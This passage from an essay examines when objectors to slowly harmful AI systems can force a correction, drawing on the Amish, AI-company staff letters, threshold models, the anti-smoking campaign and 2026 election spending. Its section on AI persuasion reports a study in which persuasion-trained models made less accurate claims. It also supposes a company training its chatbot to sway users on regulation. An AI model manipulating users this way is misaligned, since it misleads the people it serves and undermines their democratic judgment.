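The Amish are Christian communities in North America, known for horse-drawn buggies and plain dress. They decide about technology together, one device at a time, rather than rejecting it altogether as people often assume. The details vary between church districts, groups of perhaps 30 families who can reach each other by buggy.

Amish decisions about technology often start with somebody trying a new tool. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer who visited Amish communities, describes in *What Technology Wants* (2010) how a keen member asks the bishop for permission to use one. The bishop may agree if the man is ready to give it up later. Neighbours then watch how the tool affects his family and his ties with the church. The ministers discuss it, and twice a year, before communion, the baptised members meet to affirm the district's rules, called the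 Ordnung.

Around 1910 the Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, decided against telephones in the home, partly because they thought people with telephones would visit each other less. Later they allowed shared telephones in small sheds outside. Most Amish may ride in a car but not own one, because owning one would make it easy to live and work far from their neighbours.

This procedure deals with several of the ways people's wants adapt. The community decides while few members depend on the device, so few defend it. Members judge the device by its effect on the community, and a user's enthusiasm doesn't settle that question. People without the device live next door, so members can still compare life with and without it. The community can also end the trial and go back to living without the device.

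Objection among the Amish also lasts, because they are the only one of these groups that reliably replaces members who die. Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania estimated that there were about 410,000 Amish people in North America in 2025, and their number has been doubling about every twenty years. They have large families, and the great majority of their children choose baptism as adults.

But outsiders may not want to accept the restrictions of Amish life. Amish children normally leave school after eighth grade, and a baptised member who breaks the rules may be shunned, meaning other members limit their contact with him. Few Amish people vote or campaign, so their abstention protects their own way of living but puts little pressure on anyone else's government.

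Work could also weaken Amish resistance. Many men now run workshops or building crews instead of farms, and their customers expect to reach them by phone. Neighbours can't see a smartphone in a pocket the way they can see a car in the yard. A chatbot would be just as hard for a church district to notice, and harder to judge by its effects on visiting.

### Staff who see the evidence

Some harms are visible only to the companies. Nobody outside Anthropic could have studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude as Sharma and colleagues did. According to one of the Tumbler Ridge complaints that Duffy describes, several OpenAI employees recommended contacting the Canadian police about the future attacker's account months before the shooting, but their leaders overruled them. OpenAI has confirmed that it closed the account in June 2025, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not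 alerting the police.

The largest public statement by such employees is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July. Its signatories warn that companies may be close to automating AI research and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that work. The letter had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, according to Willison (2026).

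Signing the letter was less clearly an act of dissent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that both companies welcomed the letter and that Meta declined to comment. The signatories weren't yet asking anyone to slow down, and they disagreed among themselves. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

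The letter is also about a danger that could arrive quickly. It shows that many employees will speak up about AI they can't control, but it doesn't show that they would object to a popular product that makes its users a little lonelier each year.

Several things could weaken objections from staff. Employees depend on the company for their pay, and often hold shares whose value depends on the product. Those who object most strongly may resign and lose access to the evidence. New employees, like Pauly's fisheries scientists, take current practice as their starting point. Alarm can also fade. OpenAI had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack only a week before the letter, so some signatures may reflect that week's news.

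### Objectors who keep quiet

A count of people who object in public may miss many who object in private. People misstate what they want because they fear how others will react, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989), he used the idea to explain why some revolutions surprise everybody. People who dislike their government hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, which keeps it looking weak.

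Suppose eight nurses at a clinic privately think that its AI system misses illnesses. One will complain on her own, and the others need 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 colleagues to complain first. The first nurse complains, nobody joins her, and the manager concludes that she is difficult. Now suppose that one of the two nurses who needed two colleagues has a bad week and will complain after only one. She joins the first nurse, which prompts a third to complain, then a fourth, until all eight have. The number of nurses complaining has risen from one to eight, although their opinions of the system have hardly changed.

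Kuran's article appeared in April 1989, seven months before the Berlin Wall fell, and he later explained the East European revolutions in the same way. But in the German surveys, East Germans who had hidden their dislike of the regime kept some preferences they had formed under it. So people can hide one objection while having adapted their preferences about something else.

Hidden dissent and adaptation both lead to silence, but a nurse who hides her preference still wants the change and may speak up if she learns that her colleagues agree. The same news would not move a nurse whose wants have adapted. Over a long time, hidden dissent can turn into adaptation. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Kuran argues that when people keep their objections to themselves, the next generation never hears the case against the existing arrangement and sincerely supports it. He expects this to happen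 less where people can judge from their own experience, or where a few dissenters keep arguing in public.

Earlier in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter against government pressure on AI companies to give up limits on military use. They wrote that the pressure "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works elsewhere, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it helps to establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge is what everybody knows and knows that the others know, and the silent nurses lack it. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, took the number of signatures as evidence that support was stronger than people had thought.

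There is less reason to expect a large hidden opposition among the general public, because most Americans tell pollsters that they want more regulation, and admitting to worries about AI carries little stigma. People may be more careful at work, where a manager is promoting AI, or among friends who all have AI companions. Preference falsification can also hide support for a technology. An Amish man who would like a smartphone has good reason not to say so in front of his bishop, so Amish opposition to smartphones may look firmer than it is.

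Anyone can claim that a silent majority is on their side, so the claim needs a test, such as a list experiment. Researchers show half the respondents four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I wish my employer would stop using AI". If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.5, about 40% agree with the sensitive one, though no individual has revealed a view. Comparing that figure with the share who say so openly would show how much dissent is hidden. It wouldn't show when people might start to speak, and Kuran thinks such turning points are unpredictable.

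### Knowledge, size and staying power

| Group | What it knows about the harm | Size | What could end its objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-users | Effects on other people | About a third of US adults by monthly use, and shrinking | Starting to use AI, or having no way to avoid it |
| Displaced workers | Their own loss, less often its cause | Unknown | New jobs, retirement, losing touch |
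| Older people | What things were like before | Most adults today, about half in 2057 | Getting used to the change, then death |
| Injured families | One case in great detail | Dozens of suits | Settlement, defeat in court |
| Amish | Effects on their own community | About 410,000 | Work that requires the technology |
| Company staff | Records and tests that outsiders can't see | 1,324 signatures on one letter | Pay, resignation, turnover |

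The groups that know most about the harm are small. At most a few thousand employees can inspect the systems or the logs, and a few dozen families have gone to court with their transcripts. Larger groups know less. Many people who have never used a service have no firm opinion about it, and older people can describe the past but can't say how much of the change AI caused.

The people who know most about a failure are not necessarily those who can object to it for longest. Staff can lose their access by resigning, and a settlement can end a family's case before a jury hears it. Memory lasts for decades, but it covers only what people noticed at the time. Most patients could say whether their doctor used to be kind, but very few would know how early the clinic used to find cancers. Unless somebody keeps those records, eventually only retired doctors will know.

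## When a dissenting minority can force a correction

Someone who knows about a harm still has to get other people to act on it, and how many allies she needs depends largely on what she asks for. Suppose one patient in ten objects to the clinics' AI system. These patients could ask to see a human doctor themselves, without changing anyone else's care. They could ask for a targeted rule, such as requiring a doctor's signature on every serious diagnosis. Or they could ask the government to withdraw the system and bring back the doctors.

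Opting out is the easiest of these to win because it affects other people so little. In 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* that the state couldn't make Amish parents keep their children in school after eighth grade. The Amish were a tiny fraction of the population, but they didn't need to persuade anyone else to live as they did, and other children's schooling went on as before. They would have failed if they had tried to close every high school in the country.

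| Aim | What other people give up | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opting out | Almost nothing | Amish children leave school early |
| A targeted rule | Some convenience or profit | Game studios must ask performers before copying them |
| System-wide reversal | A service that many of them use | Prohibition of alcohol in the United States |

Winning an exemption can even make a larger correction less likely. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when the customers who care most about quality can leave, an organisation loses the people who would have complained loudest. If the patients who mind most move to a clinic with human doctors, there may be nobody left at the other clinics to start a petition. But their business also keeps clinics with human doctors open, which may make a later reversal possible even though these patients could never bring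 it about themselves.

### Small groups with a lot at stake

*Collective action* (Olson, 2008), a dictionary entry that summarises the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 book, explains why small groups often get their way against large ones. Suppose a rule on the clinics' AI system would be worth $30 a year to each of 10 million patients and would cost the company $100 million a year. Together the patients would gain $300 million a year, three times the company's loss. But a patient who gives $20 to the campaign gets only a ten-millionth of any benefit her money buys, and she gets the rule anyway if others pay for it. The company keeps everything it saves by defeating the rule, so it has good reason to spend millions fighting it.

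According to Olson, a group can escape this problem if it is small enough for each member's contribution to make a visible difference. A larger group needs selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person has contributed. Unions have made membership a condition of employment, and American farm organisations have taken their dues out of the rebates farmers get from cooperatives. Most consumers, taxpayers and unemployed people have nothing similar and belong to no organisation that works for them.

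This fits what has happened to objectors to AI so far. Video-game performers had a union and won a contract, but people who lose their jobs one at a time have no organization to join. Unequal stakes can also help. Olson points out that the member who wants a result most may pay for it alone while the others benefit for free. A mother who sues over her son's death may win a safety feature for every child who uses the product.

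Large groups sometimes win political fights against an industry, even though Olson's logic suggests that AI companies, which are few and rich, should win nearly every fight over a small harm to millions of people. In *Strength in Numbers* (2012), the political scientist Gunnar Trumbull argues that consumers, patients and retired people have often got policies they wanted, partly because their claims seem more legitimate than an industry's. Olson says that organising usually takes quite some time, even for groups that manage it. Slow failure gives people that time, which helps as long as they still want the correction once they have organised.

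### Voters who care more than the majority

In *Frustrated Majorities*, the political scientist Seth Hill (2022) argues that politicians who only want votes will sometimes side with an intense minority against a lukewarm majority, because they can be more certain of winning the votes of people who care intensely. Anyone can claim to care, so voters show it by doing things that take time or money, such as volunteering and donating.

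A simplified version of the idea needs only a little arithmetic. Let m be the minority's share of voters. If a candidate sides with the minority, each of its members becomes more likely to vote for her by i, and each majority voter becomes less likely to by j. She gains votes if

m × i > (1 − m) × j

A minority of 10% must therefore care more than nine times as much as the majority, and a minority of 3% more than 32 times as much. A small group can meet these ratios when j is close to zero. If patients have merely stopped noticing that their visits are shorter, few of them will vote against a candidate who promises longer ones, so a small, determined group can get its way. If patients have adapted and now prefer the AI system, j rises, and the same group may lose.

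The Anti-Saloon League, which campaigned against alcohol in the United States, is perhaps the best example of how much intensely committed voters can achieve. It told its supporters to vote for whichever candidate opposed alcohol, regardless of party, and politicians in close races needed their votes. Nationwide Prohibition began in January 1920. Modern opinion polls didn't exist yet, so nobody knows whether most Americans wanted it. But many still wanted to drink, and the country repealed it in December 1933. A reversal may last only as long as its supporters stay organised if people still want what it took away.

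Hill's model assumes that candidates know what voters want but not how strongly they want it. In a review of *Frustrated Majorities*, Goidel, Davis and Gåddie (2023) doubt that candidates know what voters want, because politicians often misjudge opinion and people mostly write to politicians they already agree with. They also ask whether anyone can predict which minorities will win, rather than only explain it afterwards, and what happens to people who lack the resources for demanding political action. In his reply, Hill stresses that politicians side with the majority when the minority is too small or doesn't care enough. AI's opponents may not yet care enough by this standard, since hardly anyone named AI as the issue that drove their vote in 2026.

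### How a protest spreads or stalls

Whether people speak up also depends on whether others do, as in the example of the eight nurses who kept quiet about their clinic's system. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others have. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 starts, the person with threshold 1 follows, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

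If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still starts, but nobody is willing to be second and the riot ends there. A newspaper would probably describe one crowd as radical and the other as peaceful with a single troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same in both.

The average willingness to join can be just as misleading. Suppose the thresholds in a crowd of 100 follow a bell curve with an average of 25, so the typical person waits for 25 others to go first. If the standard deviation, which measures how much people differ, is 12, about four people end up rioting, but if it is 13, nearly all 100 do. Granovetter placed the jump at about 12.2.

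This matters for the erosion argument because a protest depends on the few people with the lowest thresholds for joining. If only those people adapt to a slow failure and become satisfied, a protest that could have grown large never begins. Adaptation could then prevent a correction even if most people were still unhappy.

The model is a limited guide to campaigning. Nobody can measure thresholds in advance, and people usually see what their friends do rather than how many people have joined in total. Even if everyone protests, legislators still have to pass a law.

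### A quarter of a group and 3.5% of a country

Campaigners often quote two numbers for how large a minority has to be to force a change. One comes from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* by Damon Centola and colleagues (2018). They placed 194 people in ten online groups. In each round, two people saw a picture of a face, each typed a name for it, and both earned money if the names matched. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people who always used the same new name. Most of the others switched to it in groups where these people made up about a quarter or more of the members, and the old name survived in groups where they made up less.

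The result may not carry over to regulation. Nobody in the experiment cared what the face was called, but they all wanted to match, so a person who kept encountering the new name gained by adopting it. A patient who likes the clinics' AI system gains nothing by agreeing with an objector, and the company won't drop a profitable product because a quarter of its customers dislike it. The finding fits the social media trap better. Many students stay on Instagram because others do, so if a quarter of a school left for good, the rest might follow.

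Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist, and Maria Stephan collected data on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to bring down a government or win independence. Chenoweth later reported that none had failed once at least 3.5% of the population was actively taking part. In the United States, that would be about 12 million people.

Chenoweth has since warned against treating the figure as a law. *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020) calls it a rule of thumb drawn from past campaigns, whose organisers weren't trying to reach a number. Campaigns in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain from 2011 passed 3.5% and failed, while many others succeeded with fewer people. The data also cover attempts to remove a government rather than campaigns for a policy.

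The difference matters because governments often fall when soldiers and police officers refuse to act against crowds that include their relatives, whereas a rule on AI companions needs only votes in a committee. Twelve million people who march once and then vote on other issues may not persuade a single legislator, while a few thousand in the right districts might be enough, because they are asking for much less than a new government. The 3.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people a campaigner for an AI law needs to recruit.

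### Courts and local votes

A court can order a correction that no majority has asked for. The ChatGPT cases show that this works better when someone has died than when the loss is gradual. Industries can also go to court, and trade groups for internet companies have persuaded American judges to block several state laws on children's use of social media.

A local petition lets a small group call a town-wide vote on a question that officials haven't raised. *Midterm rout for data centers* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that more than half of the data centre measures in November 2026 began as citizens' initiatives, and that 77% of voters rejected development. The organisers were a minority, but they won because most of their neighbours agreed with them.

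Voters can also make a correction hard to undo. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes a Kansas measure that places a ten-year ban on data centres using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, unless another public vote lifts the ban. Requiring another vote protects the ban from lobbyists, but it also makes a mistake harder to correct.

Local votes have less effect on AI services, because a town that can refuse a building can't easily keep a chatbot off its residents' phones. National Law Review told investors that the vote results don't change the strong demand for digital infrastructure.

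### The campaign against smoking indoors

The campaign against smoking indoors is a closer parallel to slow AI failure than any revolution is. Second-hand smoke harmed people gradually, and doctors could seldom trace a death to a particular smoker. A rich industry defended a product that millions of customers wanted. In 1965 about 42% of American adults smoked, including in offices, planes and hospitals.

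Most adults didn't smoke, so a majority could have objected from the start. Few did, and even non-smokers kept ashtrays for their guests. They had come to treat the smoke as normal without liking it, rather like the Twitter users who stopped remarking on the heat. Smokers, by contrast, had a desire that cigarettes had strengthened.

In 1971 Clara Gouin founded the Group Against Smokers' Pollution, or GASP, in Maryland. Activists started similar groups in other states and had some early success with targeted rules. In 1973 the federal airline regulator required separate seating for non-smokers, and Arizona restricted smoking in some public places. In 1976 Donna Shimp, an office worker made ill by her colleagues' smoke, won a court order against New Jersey Bell. The judge noted that the company already banned smoking around its telephone equipment.

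Campaigners did worse in statewide votes. In 1978 Californians voted on a proposal to require non-smoking sections. Early polls showed support for it, but tobacco companies spent about $6 million against it, and only about 46% of voters approved. Another proposal failed in 1980. The campaigners then turned to cities, and in 1983 San Francisco passed a law on smoking at work. The companies forced a referendum on the law, outspent its defenders by about ten to one, and lost by less than a percentage point. Hundreds of other local laws followed.

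The campaign gained strength in 1986, when the US Surgeon General concluded that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer in non-smokers. Congress ended smoking on short domestic flights in 1988 and on nearly all domestic flights in 1990. California banned smoking in most indoor workplaces, including restaurants, from 1995 and in bars from 1998, 27 years after the first GASP meeting. Roughly twenty states still have no law that covers all workplaces, restaurants and bars.

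Support for a full ban mostly came after the milder rules. Gallup found that about one in six Americans wanted a total ban on smoking in restaurants in 1987, when most preferred separate areas. By 2005 just over half wanted one. One likely reason is that people who had sat in a non-smoking section could compare it with a smoky room. Here a modest rule helped build demand for a stricter one, and the public's reference point moved towards cleaner air.

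The smoking case is a hopeful comparison for AI, perhaps too hopeful, for three reasons. First, the share of adults who smoked fell to about a third by 1980 and a quarter by 1990, so a ban had fewer opponents each year, while the number of chatbot users is growing. Second, the campaign took off when it turned from the harm smokers did to themselves to the harm they did to others. An AI companion mostly affects its own user, and a friend who no longer gets a call has a weaker complaint than a waitress with lung disease. Third, after more than fifty years, the campaigners have won rules about where people may smoke but have never got cigarettes withdrawn.

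### When states need their citizens less

All these routes depend on officials having some reason to listen. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states listen not only because of elections but also because they need their citizens' labour, taxes and military service. They cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence made states more responsive. A government that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Rentier states, which live on oil or other outside income, depend less on their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues say this makes them more independent of what citizens want.

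If AI systems did most of the work, governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits, much as rentier states fund themselves with oil revenue. Unions would lose leverage because employers could replace strikers with AI systems. Protest would also become less effective. Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, but automated security forces might not, and a state with good enough surveillance could stop a protest before it began.

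Suppose people do 60% of a country's work, about the share of US national income that goes to labour. If 3.5% of workers strike, about 2.1% of the work stops. If AI systems later do 90% of the work, the same strike stops only 0.35%, and 21% of workers would have to strike to stop as much as before. But this treats all work as equally easy to replace. If the remaining workers run the power stations or check the AI systems, a small strike could do enormous damage, and those workers would have more leverage than they do today.

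Elections may also keep governments responsive to citizens they don't depend on much economically, at least where democracy is already secure. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, although it was one long before it found any. However, both examples come from states that still need workers, tax collectors and police officers, and no state has yet had to answer to citizens it hardly needed for anything.

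For now, the US government depends heavily on taxing wages. In 2024, individual income taxes and payroll taxes brought in more than 80% of federal revenue, and most of that came from wages. If the share from wages falls over the coming decades, a campaign that relies on strikes is more likely to succeed now than later, even if nobody's preferences adapt.

### AI persuasion

Companies could also try to change objectors' minds. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 AI models. These conversations changed people's opinions more than reading a written message did, and roughly two fifths of the effect remained after a month. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. The models were most persuasive when they included many factual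 claims, but the changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

A company could train its chatbot to answer questions about AI regulation in the company's favour. Those answers would reach people who never watch campaign advertisements, and would do so when they had asked for information. The experiment probably overstates the effect, since its participants had agreed to spend several minutes on politics and most users open a chatbot for other reasons. But a small effect repeated across hundreds of millions of users could still shift a close vote.

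Dissenters can use the same tools. A company could always hire copywriters, so a group of volunteers may gain more from cheap persuasive writing. But the owner of a popular chatbot, unlike the dissenters, controls what it says by default. A rule that made companies disclose how they train their chatbots to discuss regulation would at least let outsiders check.

### What campaign money bought in 2026

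The AI industry's spending on the 2026 US midterms achieved less than its donors had hoped. Most of it went through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million, and that 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won. Many of them were in safe seats, so that record is less impressive than it sounds.

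White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that super PACs for the cryptocurrency and AI industries had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races they entered that were called by the morning after the election. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning ones. Much of this was cryptocurrency money, and the donors may simply have backed the wrong party, since Democrats won heavily across the country. Elon Musk also backed Republicans, with a larger sum. According to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, he spent about $224 million supporting them in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races.

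Leading the Future won its best-known victory in June, when Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress. The group had spent $8 million against him. But Public First, a rival group that supports stricter rules and is partly funded by Anthropic, had spent $15 million for him, so money alone can't explain his defeat.

The victory was costly. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had promised Leading the Future another $25 million but withdrew the offer after strong protests from his company's employees. They were a small group with no votes to offer, but they changed what he did with his money. By late October, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that AI super PACs were changing their tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash.

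The money also did not reliably win agreement. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then publicly supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. In the local data centre contests, technology companies and their allies outspent the campaigners by about 100 to 1, according to a group on the campaigners' side, but lost almost everywhere.

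The AI industry's election spending may still pay off, because the industry mostly needs Congress to do nothing. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can stop one. A company that wants to keep a popular service as it is needs only that blocking minority, while its opponents need a majority in both chambers and a president who will sign. Before the election, Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, which monitors political money, said in *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News, 2026) that the spending was working and would pay off once the new Congress took office. The 2026 results show that money failed to win many close elections, but they can't settle whether it will pay off in Congress.

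### When a minority is enough

For a minority to win a correction at the national level, most of these conditions probably have to hold:

- It asks for an exemption or a rule, and the service stays available.
- Most people don't mind the rule, even if they wouldn't campaign for it.
- The objectors have something that officials or companies need or fear, such as a strong court case, scarce labour or votes in close races.
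- Somebody has measured the harm in a way that judges and legislators accept.
- The group can recruit new members for as long as the campaign takes, which may be decades.

Patients who want a doctor to check serious diagnoses could meet all the conditions for forcing a correction. Most other patients would hardly notice the rule, doctors could refuse to work without it, and records of late diagnoses would provide the evidence. If the same patients wanted the AI system withdrawn, everyone who prefers it would oppose them. The minority would first have to become a majority, and then remain one until there were enough doctors again.

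A small group has a better chance of reversing a system when most people already want it gone and are waiting for others to act. Students who would pay for everyone to leave Instagram already want the change, so they only need enough people to quit on the same day. A few hundred committed students might be able to arrange that.
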